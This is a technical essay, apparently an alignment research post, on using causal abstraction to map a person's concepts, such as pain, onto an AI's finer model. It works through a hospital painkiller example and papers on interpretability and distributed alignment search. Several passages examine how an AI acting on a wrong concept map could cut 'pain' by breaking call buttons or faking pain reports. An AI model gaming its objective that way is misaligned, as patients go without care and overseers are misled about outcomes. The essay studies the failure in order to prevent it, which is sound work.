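They also object that abstraction explains coarse interventions in terms of fine ones, which themselves need explaining. To say which actions count as interventions on the fine model, we would need an even finer model, and so on without end. They make an exception for artificial neural networks, where setting a neuron's activation has a clear meaning because the network was built as a causal model.

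A defender of abstraction can reply that the coarse model never made the failed prediction, because the allowed interventions are the four joint settings of lamp and heater, and do(lamp = off) is not one of them. If we keep the same rule and list only the joint settings, the coarse model is valid. The defender can also accept that an interpretation is necessary but deny that abstraction has to provide it. On this view, the coarse model inherits its interpretation from the fine model. Rubenstein and colleagues claim only that if the fine interventions correspond to physical procedures, the coarse ones do too, because each coarse intervention is the counterpart of at least one fine intervention.

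This reply seems right about the mathematics, but a person who hears "the AI turned off the lamp" will use their own rule for what that means, and probably won't consult a list of allowed interventions. So when the AI explains the plan, it has to report the whole translation, "lamp off and heater off", even if the person asked only about the lamp.

The regress is less of a problem for an AI than for a scientist. An AI directly controls its own output, such as a command to dispense drug 1, and what it means to set that output is about as clear as what it means to set a neuron. But someone still has to connect the command to the person's terms, and the rule that derives ω from the state map doesn't do this. Fixing the command leaves every combination of treatment, injury and pain conceivable, so the rule translates "dispense drug 1" as no intervention. To get "treat the patient", a modeller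 has to stipulate that translation or make the AI's commands part of the context.

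## AI actions that have no counterpart in the human's model

Interventions on the person's model of the patient set treatment, injury or pain. An AI on the same ward can do many things that match none of these. Such actions fall into four kinds, with some overlap:

- Some actions set a variable that the person's model ignores. Breaking the call button, do(K=1), is one.
- Some set only part of a cell. Withholding drug 1, do(D1=0), leaves open whether the patient gets any treatment.
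- Some have possible results that match no single coarse intervention. In the earlier example of two lamps and a floodlight, switching off both lamps means that the two rooms are either both lit or both dark. No setting of "room 1 is lit" and "room 2 is lit" has that result.
- Some change how a variable responds to its causes without fixing its value. An antidote that cancels both painkillers replaces S = J and not (D1 or D2) with S = J.

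Geiger and colleagues break constructive abstraction into three operations: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values. Dropping K causes the difficulty with the call button, and merging D1 and D2 into T causes the difficulty with drug 1. Any model much simpler than the AI's drops and merges a great deal, so we should expect many of the AI's actions to have no counterpart in it.

### How the definitions treat these actions

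A definition can leave an AI action with no counterpart in the human's model out of the comparison, count it as doing nothing, or rule out the abstraction because of it. In the table, doing nothing is assumed to be an allowed intervention. The last column covers the version of constructive abstraction used by Geiger et al. and Zaghw et al., which translates only interventions on complete cells.

| Action | Uniform transformation | τ-abstraction | Strong abstraction | Complete cells only |
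|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the call button | modeller chooses whether to include it and what it means | left out, or counts as doing nothing | counts as doing nothing | left out |
| Withhold drug 1 | left out, or abstraction fails | left out, or abstraction fails | abstraction fails | left out |
| Switch off both lamps | left out, or abstraction fails | left out | left out | does not apply, as the rooms share the floodlight |

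None of these definitions covers the antidote, because they deal only with interventions that fix values.

An action that a definition leaves out may still do harm. If 49 of the 99 voters are in favour, forcing one more to vote yes changes who wins. But a single forced vote has no translation, so even strong abstraction ignores it. Beckers and Halpern also undercount the interventions without a translation in their own example. Switching off lamp 1 alone has none, because it rules out only the combination of a lit room 1 and a dark room 2, yet they write that switching off both lamps is the only such intervention.

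### The do(K=1) test

The report map, which takes "pain" to mean the pain report, passed the test under every distribution when the person's equation had the noise term W for pain that lapses by itself. It fails once we allow do(K=1), which breaks the button, and translate it as doing nothing. For an untreated, injured patient, do(K=1) changes P from 1 to 0, but W has only one value in each coarse context, so it cannot account for both values of P. The signal map still passes. We don't have to stipulate this translation of do(K=1), because it follows from the rule that derives ω from the state map.

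Under the test, an action that counts as doing nothing must leave the coarse state unchanged. This is a special case of the condition that interventions with the same translation must have the same coarse effects. The requirement doesn't involve the person's equations, so an AI can check it using only its own model and the state map, even if the person's causal beliefs are vague or wrong.

Beckers and Halpern's energy example fails in the same way, and they respond by disallowing interventions on mass alone. That is reasonable for a physicist who does not plan to change the mass. If we disallowed do(K=1), the report map would pass again, but the AI could still break the button. To rule out this error, the definition must therefore include the AI's own actions in the set of allowed interventions.

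Including these actions in the list of interventions isn't enough if the modeller can choose ω freely, as in exact and uniform transformations. The modeller could then translate do(K=1) as do(P=0), "stop the pain", and the report map would satisfy the definition. The requirement that ω preserve order rules this out only if the list also includes breaking the button and then faking a report, do(K=1, R=1). That intervention includes do(K=1), so its translation would have to keep P at 0, but the faked report makes P equal to 1.

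Deriving ω also leaves a loophole if W is an ordinary variable that the modeller computes from K. Breaking the button then becomes do(W=1), "make the pain lapse". The report map ignores the pain signal, and it passes unless the AI can also act on that signal. To close the loophole, the person has to say that breaking a call button is not a way of making pain lapse.

### Testing the variables outside every cell

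The fine variables that a summary ignores usually go into a leftover cell that nobody tests. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, argue that calling a variable irrelevant is a strong empirical claim that needs testing. They assign all the ignored variables to a dummy coarse variable, Φ, which has no equation and no values. In some trials, the tester overwrites the ignored variables with random values but makes no corresponding change to the coarse model. Any resulting change in the coarse description counts as an error.

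Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a predator-prey population and an old microprocessor. Each system had a summary known to be good and some that were deliberately broken. In six further experiments with subtle faults, their measure detected the fault in all six when it included Φ and in four when it didn't. Interchange intervention accuracy, a measure developed for neural networks, detected the fault in only two. Including Φ had a drawback in one experiment, where the random values sometimes made the valid summary look worse and harder to distinguish from the faulty one.

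In the painkiller example, the report map ignores S and K, and randomising either one can change the report, so the map fails. The signal map ignores R and K, neither of which affects the pain signal, so it passes. But the signal map would also fail if the AI's model included the nerve between the injury and the signal, even if the AI could not reach that nerve. For translating values, it is better to test the actions the AI can take than to randomise everything the person's model ignores.

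Random trials can also miss rare actions. Méloux and colleagues found that if a summary is wrong for a fraction p of the inputs, the number of trials needed to detect the fault is proportional to 1/p. If one command in a million disables call buttons, random testing will probably need millions of trials to find that command, but an AI searching for ways to reduce reported pain may find it directly.

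### Soft interventions

A *hard* intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant. A *soft* intervention, such as the antidote, replaces it with a new equation that may still depend on the variable's causes. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends τ-abstraction to soft interventions, provided the new equation adds no causes.

That condition excludes a rule such as "give drug 1 to injured patients only", which makes D1 depend on J. But a rule for choosing among hard interventions needs no new theory, provided that the AI bases its choice on things the choice doesn't affect. In each context, the rule amounts to one particular hard intervention, and a uniform transformation gets every allowed intervention right in every context. An exact transformation doesn't guarantee this, which is why the map that swapped "well" and "unwell"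 did harm once the AI had run a genetic test.

Soft interventions can supply translations that hard ones lack. In an example from Massidda and colleagues, a fine model adds two one-digit binary numbers and stores the answer as two digits, while the coarse model stores it as one number from 0 to 3. Forcing the last digit to 1 sets only half of the cell, and the answer could still be 1 or 3. No hard coarse intervention fits, but a soft one does:

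answer = 2 × first number × second number + 1.

Under the signal map, the antidote that cancels both painkillers also has a soft translation, P = J. An antidote that cancels only drug 1 has none, because whether a treated patient is in pain would then depend on which drug they took.

Withholding drug 1 still has no translation, because the patient's treatment then depends on whether they got drug 2, and the coarse context records only whether they would have got at least one of the drugs. The adding example differs because the unforced digit depends only on the two inputs, which the coarse model contains. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* avoids the problem by giving both models the same exogenous variables. It translates setting a single fine variable as a *parametric* intervention, which alters part of an existing coarse equation, and proves that the result is a uniform transformation.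 For the painkillers, "T = E1 or E2" would become "T = E2", where E1 and E2 are the exogenous causes of the two drugs. But the person's model would then need a separate noise term for each drug, and the single treatment variable was meant to avoid that distinction.

Massidda and colleagues first require the two models to agree on the final state in every context, as τ-abstraction does. They show that this leaves the translation of a soft intervention ambiguous, because two different coarse equations can give the same results in every situation that actually arises. To remove the ambiguity, they also require agreement in situations that never arise. From any conceivable fine state x, one round of applying the fine equations must match one round of applying the coarse ones:

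τ(F_i(x, u)) = G_ω(i)(τ(x), τ_U(u)), for every state x and context u,

where F_i and G_ω(i) are the two sets of equations after the intervention.

This is too strict for translating values. Suppose again that a nerve N carries the injury to the pain signal, so that N = J and S = (N and not (D1 or D2)). In the conceivable state with an injury, no drug and N = 0, applying the fine equations once gives no pain signal, but the person's equation gives pain. The signal map therefore fails even if nobody can act on the nerve, and it would pass only if the person's model included every step between injury and pain. The example also shows that Massidda and colleagues' definition can differ from τ-abstraction when the summary skips an intermediate variable, although they write that the two coincide when all interventions are hard.

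Another approach, from *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), represents each variable's equation as a second variable, so that changing the equation is a hard intervention on the second variable. In the paper's simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries vote on how much to pollute, and the interventions change the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might. The coarse model treats each country as a single agent, and a neural network learned to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences. When the countries used median voting, the predictions had a total error of 0.142, compared with 1.248 for predicting no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the error was 5.077, worse than the 4.645 for predicting no change. Whether a change in citizens' preferences has a usable counterpart at the level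 of countries therefore depends on how the countries vote.

Jørgensen and colleagues put few general restrictions on the intervention map because they think any others should come from the context. When the aim is to translate values, the person has to supply those restrictions by saying what the actions mean.

### Forbidding the action, ignoring it, naming it or asking

Suppose the AI can also give a nerve block L that the person has never heard of, so that S = J and not (D1 or D2) and not L. Under the signal map, do(L=1) counts as doing nothing, yet it changes P from 1 to 0. Under the report map, the same is true of breaking the call button. The test flags both actions but doesn't distinguish the nerve block, which cures the pain, from breaking the button, which hides it.

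Suppose also that the block leaves the patient numb, and that the person would count numbness as a loss of c if they knew about it. For an injured patient, doing nothing then has a utility of −10, a drug −1 and the block −c. Neither model contains c, and each possible response to an untranslatable action amounts to a different assumption about c.

Forbidding such actions treats c as too large to risk. Doing so loses at most 1 point per patient if the drugs work, but can lose up to 10 if a patient is allergic to both. A ban also limits the damage from a wrong state map. An AI that uses the report map and is forbidden to break buttons will give the drug, although it will still neglect patients whose buttons were already broken. A strict ban would also cover withholding drug 1, forcing a single vote, and most other detailed actions, so it could leave the AI with very few permitted actions.

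Treating the effects as noise sets c to 0. The AI then describes the block as a lapse of pain, W = 1, and gives it to everyone because the drug loses 1 point and the block appears to lose none. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) defines a *projection* that moves variables from the model into its noise while keeping the causal links among the remaining variables. Interventions can no longer set the moved variables, so projection suits variables that the AI leaves alone but not ones it acts on.

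This response can be improved for actions on part of a cell. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* also allows soft coarse interventions, which draw a variable's value from a chosen distribution. If each drug is given independently to half of the patients, withholding drug 1 lowers the probability of treatment from 3/4 to 1/2, and a soft coarse intervention can assign treatment (T) with probability 1/2. The resulting forecast is right on average, but it doesn't identify which patients lose their treatment.

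Extending the person's model means adding a variable B for the block, with P = J and not T and not B. The AI can supply this equation, and the model then predicts pain correctly. Schooltink and Zennaro give a condition for checking whether such an addition fits the old model. New variables must not connect the old variables through causal paths or common causes that the old model lacks. A block that affects only pain meets this condition. If it also made patients sleepy by another route, it would be a common cause of pain and sleep, and the person would have to revise their beliefs about how the two are related.

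The extended model still needs a value for B. If the AI sets B to 0 by default, it will numb everyone, just as it does when it treats the block as noise. The same default would let the AI disable call buttons to save a little electricity, though most people would want patients to be able to call for help.

The AI can find out c by referring the action to a person. Suppose a patient is allergic to both drugs, and the AI thinks c is 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. Giving the block and doing nothing both have an expected utility of −10. If the AI asks first, it gives the block when c is 0 and does nothing otherwise, which has an expected utility of −1. Asking is worthwhile if the delay reduces utility by less than 9 points. Asking can also correct the state map. An AI with the report map would have to ask whether it may end a patient's "pain" by breaking the call button,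 and the answer would show that it had misunderstood the word.

This assumes that the person understands the question and can form a view about numbness, and that the AI describes the action fully. People also have limited time, so the AI needs a rule for which actions to ask about. The do(K=1) test is a natural filter, but it flags only actions that change something the person's model contains. Under the signal map, breaking a call button changes nothing in that model, so the AI wouldn't ask about it, even if the person cares a great deal that patients can call for help.

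## Clustered variables and distributed representations

An AI that asks whether it may end a patient's "pain" must already have linked the word to something in its own model. Constructive abstraction, the strictest of the definitions, requires each variable in the person's model to have a place of its own there. Beckers and Halpern define it as a strong abstraction in which each coarse variable depends only on its own cell of fine variables, and the cells don't overlap. The state map then splits into separate maps,

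τ(fine state) = (τ₁(z₁), …, τₙ(zₙ)),

where zᵢ is the setting of cell i.

This partition gives each concept a location. Under the signal map, pain is located at S, so someone can check whether the patient is in pain by looking only at S, and can stop the pain by setting S without intervening on the variables for treatment or injury.

A cell can contain several variables that mean little separately. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that compares two numbers, x₁ and x₂. One unit holds max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another holds max(0, x₂ − x₁). The numbers are the same exactly when the two units hold equal values, so this pair is the cell for "same".

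### Strong abstractions without a partition

Beckers and Halpern conjecture that any strong abstraction is constructive, and so includes the partition, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions that they don't list.

Englberger and Dhami (2025) give two counterexamples to this in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*. In the first, two fine variables A and B hold real numbers, and two concepts lie along perpendicular directions that are tilted relative to the axes, for instance C1 = (A + B)/√2 and C2 = (A − B)/√2. Each concept depends on both variables, so the variables cannot be partitioned between the concepts. The second example adds a third concept in the same plane, where three directions cannot all be perpendicular to one another.

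These examples show that concepts can lack separate cells, but they don't seem to refute the conjecture as stated. In a strong abstraction, every coarse intervention must be the translation of a fine intervention that fixes variables. A fine counterpart of do(C1=0) would have to fix C1 and leave C2 free. Fixing A alone ties the two concepts together (C1 + C2 = √2·A), and fixing both A and B fixes both concepts. So do(C1=0) has no counterpart, and the abstraction isn't strong. In the second example, most coarse states also lack a fine counterpart if, for instance, the three directions are 120 degrees apart, because the values of the concepts then always add up to zero. Both examples need interventions along tilted directions, which Beckers and Halpern's definition doesn't include.

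An invented case is a better counterexample. Two pumps, X1 and X2, deliver a painkiller, and both follow the same exogenous order to be on or off. A valve M, with its own exogenous cause, decides which pump supplies which patient. If M = 0, pump 1 supplies patient 1 and pump 2 supplies patient 2. If M = 1, they swap patients. The person's model has only two variables, Y1 and Y2, which record whether patient 1 and patient 2 respectively get the drug, and both copy a single exogenous order.

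There are 27 possible interventions on the fine model, since each of the three variables can be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1. Beckers and Halpern's rule translates them as follows:

| Fine intervention | Translation |
|---|---|
| nothing, or the valve alone | ∅ |
| the valve and one pump | setting the drug for the patient whom that pump supplies |
| one pump without the valve | none |
| both pumps to the same value, without the valve | setting both patients to that value |
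| both pumps to different values, without the valve | none |
| the valve and both pumps | setting both patients |

The two models agree wherever a translation exists. For example, moving the valve alone changes nothing for the patients, because both pumps are in the same state. Every intervention on the person's model also has a counterpart, so this is a strong abstraction. But Y1 and Y2 each depend on all three fine variables, so the state map isn't constructive. The conjecture is therefore false unless the unlisted conditions exclude this case.

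A state map that ignores the valve and takes "patient 1 gets the drug" to mean that pump 1 is on does give a constructive abstraction. An AI that used this map to treat only patient 1 would switch on pump 1 even when the valve sends the pump's output to patient 2. The partition requirement therefore allows this wrong translation even though it rules out the right one.

### Concepts spread over many units

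Neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to store several pieces of information in the same units, so they rarely have a separate place for each concept. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a task used with infants and chimpanzees, in which the subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious method is to judge each pair separately and then compare the two judgements. Earlier researchers trained a network on this task and looked for groups of units that held the two judgements. They found no such groups, but they did find both judgements after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

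Geiger and colleagues show how this can happen with a model that computes whether two binary inputs are both 1. We can read X1 as "the patient is injured" and X2 as "the patient is untreated", so that the output is pain. Two intermediate variables hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

- Y1 = 0.94·X1 + 0.34·X2
- Y2 = −0.34·X1 + 0.94·X2

An injured, untreated patient has Y1 = 1.28 and Y2 = 0.60. To represent the same patient as uninjured, we have to change Y1 to 0.34 and Y2 to 0.94. The injury is encoded across both variables, and changing only one of them disturbs both the injury and treatment concepts. Rotating the coordinates back gives each concept its own variable.

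Geiger and colleagues propose to repair this by allowing an invertible change of coordinates first and requiring a partition afterwards. If F applies all the fine equations once and φ is the change of coordinates, the equations in the new coordinates are φ ∘ F ∘ φ⁻¹, which converts back to the old coordinates, applies the old equations and converts the result to the new coordinates. They prove that the rewritten model is an exact transformation of the original, provided that the interventions are rewritten too. The person's model is a *distributed abstraction* if it is a constructive abstraction of some rewritten version of the fine model.

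This also fixes the pump example. The valve M, together with Y1 and Y2, determines the state of both pumps, so (M, Y1, Y2) is an invertible change of coordinates in which each patient's treatment has its own variable. Setting Y1 now means setting whichever pump currently supplies patient 1. This is not an ordinary intervention on a pump, because the pump it affects depends on the valve. Geiger and colleagues accept such operations if they combine as ordinary interventions do. Operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a later operation on a variable must override an earlier one on the same variable.

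Researchers usually look for the new coordinates with *distributed alignment search*, which tests a proposed change of coordinates in five steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Convert the chosen layer to the new coordinates in both runs.
3. In the base run, replace the coordinates assigned to the concept with their values from the source run.
4. Convert back and let the network finish.
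5. Compare its output with the output of the coarse model after the same swap.

The proportion of matches is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. The search adjusts the change of coordinates to raise this accuracy, without changing the network. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) gives the usual reason for using this method, that swapping individual units assumes a concept is located in a particular set of units. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses the method to look for the steps of an arithmetic procedure in a language model, and confines each step to a few directions in activation space.

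### Which changes of coordinates are safe

An invertible change of coordinates can also destroy a partition. Zaghw and colleagues give an example with two binary variables, X1 and X2, each of which is the cell for one concept. The new coordinates are

Y1 = X1 ⊕ X2 and Y2 = X2,

where ⊕ (XOR) is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose that X1 means "in pain" and X2 means "awake". In the old coordinates, do(X1=0) stops the pain. In the new ones, the same operation copies the current value of Y2 into Y1, because the patient is free of pain exactly when Y1 and Y2 are equal. Copying a value isn't an intervention that sets a variable to a constant. Pain also depends on both Y1 and Y2 now, while wakefulness still depends on Y2, so the two concepts cannot have separate cells. The rewritten model gives the same predictions under the rewritten interventions, so exactness survives and constructiveness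 doesn't.

Zaghw and colleagues prove exactly which changes are always safe. Fix a division of the fine variables into blocks, with one concept for each block. An invertible change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it has the form

T = σ ∘ D,

where D changes coordinates invertibly within each block, and σ then moves coordinates to new positions that allow the same values. The record of which block belongs to which concept has to move with the coordinates. Any other change destroys at least one abstraction, namely the one that keeps the complete value of every block.

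A particular abstraction may still survive a change outside this class. In their example, the blocks are {X1, X2} and {X3, X4}, the concepts are X1 ⊕ X2 and X3 ⊕ X4, and the change adds X3 to both variables of the first block:

T(x) = (x1 ⊕ x3, x2 ⊕ x3, x3, x4).

The two copies of X3 cancel out, so each concept still depends only on its own block. Zaghw and colleagues count this abstraction as preserved, although strictly only part of it is, because an operation that used to set the first block to constants now sets it to values that depend on X3.

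The theorem is reassuring for someone who has already found the right blocks, but someone still looking for the pain variable needs changes outside the safe class. Rotating a layer, for example, mixes units from separate blocks and can produce a constructive abstraction where there was none. The XOR change is another example. Applying it twice restores the original variables, so someone who started with Y1 and Y2 could use it to find pain and wakefulness.

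### Any algorithm in any network

The painkiller patient has six binary variables, and so 64 conceivable states. If a concept must be one of these variables or its opposite, "pain" has 12 possible meanings. If we can also combine variables by XOR, the closest thing to a linear map for binary variables, it has 126. If we allow every invertible change to six new binary variables, "pain" can be 1 in any 32 of the 64 states and 0 in the rest, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible meanings. Most of these will conflict with the person's causal equations, but when we are free to choose the coordinates, the equations can end up ruling out very little.

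Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this for neural networks. Their theorem covers any network and any algorithm, meaning a coarse causal model with the same inputs and outputs as the network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different hidden states.
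- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, some change of coordinates makes the algorithm a distributed abstraction of the network. As in interchange abstraction, the two models need to agree only on values that an input or an earlier intervention of the same kind could produce.

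The proof works roughly as follows. Because no layer loses information, the input can be recovered from the hidden state, and so can the value that each of the algorithm's variables would have for that input. The new coordinates put each of these values in its own slot and all other information in a spare slot. Replacing the value in one slot with its value from another input usually gives a combination that matches no state the network reaches by itself. The map can therefore send this combination to an unused hidden state, chosen so that the rest of the network gives the same output as the algorithm. The proof repeats this layer by layer.

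The theorem keeps the meanings of the network's inputs and outputs fixed. It allows reinterpretation only of what lies between them, which is where the latent variables that people care about usually are.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost surely loses no information if its numbers have unlimited precision. The last assumption is the most restrictive because it limits the result to algorithms that give the same answers as the network, but their experiments suggest that this often doesn't matter in practice.

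### Tests on untrained networks

In the first experiment, a small three-layer network learned to compare two pairs of objects, with each of the four objects represented by four input numbers. Sutter and colleagues tried three options for changing coordinates: no change, a linear map that preserves lengths and angles, and a flexible non-linear map in the form of an invertible neural network. With linear maps, accuracy for the two judgements fell substantially in the third layer, which an investigator could take as evidence about where the network makes them. With the non-linear map, accuracy was close to the maximum in every layer, so that evidence disappeared. The non-linear map also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, in the best of five runs.

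The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the right completion is "Juana". The coarse model had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names.

| Pythia model | Solves the task? | Accuracy with a non-linear map |
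|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, trained | yes | near-perfect |
| 31 and 70 million parameters, trained | no | lower |
| all sizes, random weights | no | perfect |

The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. Simpler non-linear maps reached perfect accuracy only as training advanced. Linear maps came close only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

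A model with random weights hasn't learned who receives the mango, but its activations still contain information about the sentence, and the map has learned to compute the answer from that information. A perfect score can therefore come from the map's training, without the network having learned the answer.

For one coarse model, accuracy stayed around 50% even with non-linear maps. This model copies the first object into an intermediate variable and works out the answer from there. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the difficulty as a sign that the maps guaranteed by the theorem are hard to find. But Sutter and colleagues attribute it to the limited capacity of their map, and they found maps for the other algorithms without much trouble, including on untrained networks.

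### Linear maps, simple maps and new inputs

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does so explicitly, on the grounds that a successful fit proves less when the map is non-linear. Some evidence suggests that this restriction suits language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a large pretrained model stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. However, Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes score higher than the network does on the task, so linear maps may also be performing some of the computation attributed to the network.

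Linearity is also specific to how a particular kind of network stores information, and an AI's causal model of a hospital may not be linear. In the pump example, whether patient 1 gets the drug is given by X1 ⊕ M·(X1 ⊕ X2) in binary arithmetic. The product makes this non-linear, so a ban on non-linear maps excludes the correct translation, even though the rule is simple enough for a nurse to state.

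Limiting the complexity of the map would admit the rule for the pumps and exclude enormous lookup tables, but it is hard to know where to set the limit. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same debate about *probes*, small models trained to read a concept from a network's activations, and never settled it. Some controlled for how much a probe could memorise, and others measured how accuracy increased with the probe's complexity. Neither approach establishes how complex a map can be before it computes a concept itself rather than finding it in the network.

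*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) avoids choosing that level by comparing the fit with the same method's fit to randomised networks. If b out of B randomised networks fit at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). If an eight-layer map fit 99 untrained Pythia models perfectly, the p-value would be 1, so its perfect fit to the trained model would not be evidence for the abstraction. If a linear map fit none of the 99 as well as it fit the trained model, the p-value would be 0.01. The test is stricter with powerful maps but doesn't ban them. But it needs a sensible way to randomise the AI's model, which is easier for a network's weights than for an explicit model of the world.

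Another reply is to require the map to work on inputs unlike those used to find it. The maps of Sutter and colleagues worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low on names that had not appeared in training. The theorem shows only that a map exists, and that map could just store the right answer for each known input. Success on unfamiliar inputs is therefore much better evidence than a good fit alone.

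*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that such success is possible. The researchers tried to predict when a language model would answer correctly, on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One method checked whether the model's activations contained the key variables of the expected algorithm, and another predicted from the values of those variables. On unfamiliar inputs, both did better than methods that used features without regard to their causal role. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, the study used only linear maps.

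The most important unfamiliar inputs for translating values are the situations that the AI's policies can produce, such as a ward with broken call buttons.

### Which operations may count

In response to the theorem, Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that each change of coordinates determines which operations on the fine model count as setting a concept, so restricting the maps amounts to restricting the operations. Some of these operations are strange. In one of their examples, a circuit compares two pairs of inputs. It has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but a change of coordinates turns the circuit into one that checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. To set "the first pair matches" to true in the new circuit, someone has to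 fix the first variable of the original and also rewrite the second variable's equation so that it compares only the second pair.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept this. They say a system implements an algorithm if some suitable change of coordinates makes the algorithm a constructive abstraction of the system, and they are willing to count every invertible change as suitable. The operations always combine like ordinary interventions, so anyone who can perform them can, in principle, completely control the system in the algorithm's terms. They compare the triviality theorem with *Robust agents learn causal world models*, which also infers internal structure from successful behaviour without limiting how complicated the mapping can be.

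Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that not every such implementation explains much. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, and an algorithm helps with this only if its variables are native to how the system works. For example, a child who has grasped "same" and "different" for shapes and faces should also be able to apply them to arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with the arrows, success with shapes and faces didn't establish that the child had the general concept. They therefore expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the kind of system and the purpose of the explanation.

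For translating values, a more definite restriction is that someone should be able to carry out the operation that sets a concept, or at least describe it without a lookup table to the person whose values are being translated. Setting whichever pump supplies patient 1 meets this restriction, because a nurse can look at the valve and choose the pump. The maps constructed in the proof don't, because their operations replace one hidden state with another chosen only because it gives the desired output. A person told that such an operation "stops the pain" could not check the description against anything they know. The restriction isn't fully precise, since it depends on who is acting and what they understand, and it would be hard to apply to concepts that nobody can change directly.

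### A perfect fit to the person's own mistakes

The proof of the triviality theorem assigns each of the algorithm's variables the value that the algorithm would compute from the input. This is awkward for human values because, if the algorithm is the person's model, "pain" then refers to whatever the person would have concluded from the same inputs.

Suppose again that D2 is inert and the AI knows this, so in its model S = J and not D1. The hospital sends a nurse to every injured patient whose chart lists no painkiller. The person believes that both drugs work and that the nurse comes because the patient is in pain, so they predict a visit when P = 1, where P = J and not (D1 or D2). The AI predicts visits from the chart. Both are always right about the visits, so if visits are the only output in the test, the constructed map can fit the person's model perfectly by translating "pain" as J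 and not (D1 or D2).

| Treatment of an injured patient | Carried-over utility with the fitted map | Carried-over utility with the signal map |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | −1 | −1 |
| D2 | −1 | −11 |

An AI that used the fitted map would be indifferent between the two drugs, although only one of them works in its own model. The AI's model was useful because it contains things the person doesn't know, and the fitted map loses that advantage. The score would be the same if the AI's model had no variable for pain.

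Restricting the maps doesn't solve this problem. To predict visits, a network has to compute whether an injured patient's chart lists a painkiller, and it may well store the answer along a single direction. A linear map could find that direction and work for patients with unfamiliar names, and untrained networks might not match it. The replies to the triviality theorem can establish that a network really uses some variable the way the person's model describes, but not that this variable is pain. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the map between a given pair of models isn't unique.

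As with the reflex map, a better test would include an effect of pain, such as whether the patient sleeps, and would set "pain" directly. Blocking the pain signal lets injured patients who received D2 sleep, while changing the variable that records the chart does not. But no map fits this test perfectly, because these patients lie awake when nobody intervenes, and the person's model predicts that they sleep. Anyone who accepts only perfect fits would have to reject the signal map along with the others.

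## Measuring how far a human's model is from an exact abstraction

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern propose a way to measure how badly each map fits, rather than accept only perfect fits.

Their measure starts from a distance d between coarse states, which the modeller chooses. For each fine context u and allowed intervention i, we compare the translated result of the fine model with the prediction of the coarse one. The distance between the models is the largest gap we find, using the context map that keeps this largest gap as small as possible:

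d_τ = min over τ_U of max over u and i of d( τ(M_fine(u, i)), M_coarse(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i)) )

If d_τ is at most α, the coarse model is an *approximate abstraction* with error α. An error of 0 gives back τ-abstraction.

We can try this on the patients for whom D2 is inert. The person believes that both drugs work and that pain keeps people awake. Let d count how many of the four variables treatment, injury, pain and wakefulness differ, and allow interventions on complete cells. Under the signal map, an injured patient who gets only D2 is in pain and awake, while the person predicts neither, so the distance is 2. Under the fitted map, which takes "pain" from the patient's chart, the same patient is free of pain, so the person's prediction is wrong only about wakefulness. The prediction is also wrong only about wakefulness when the chart record is changed directly, so the distance under the fitted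 map is 1.

The wrong map therefore scores better, because the measure penalizes the signal map for the person's false belief about D2. It penalizes the map twice for that belief, since the error about pain leads to an error about sleep.

### Contexts with probabilities

If contexts have probabilities, *Approximate Causal Abstraction* replaces the largest gap over contexts with the average gap, but still takes the largest value over interventions. The context map must turn the distribution over fine contexts into the distribution over coarse ones. If only serious errors matter, a variant uses the probability that the gap is at least some threshold β. Another variant also averages over the ways of carrying out each coarse intervention, so unlikely ways add little to the result. For example, someone could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but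 this is very unlikely if the room is heated by a heater with a fan.

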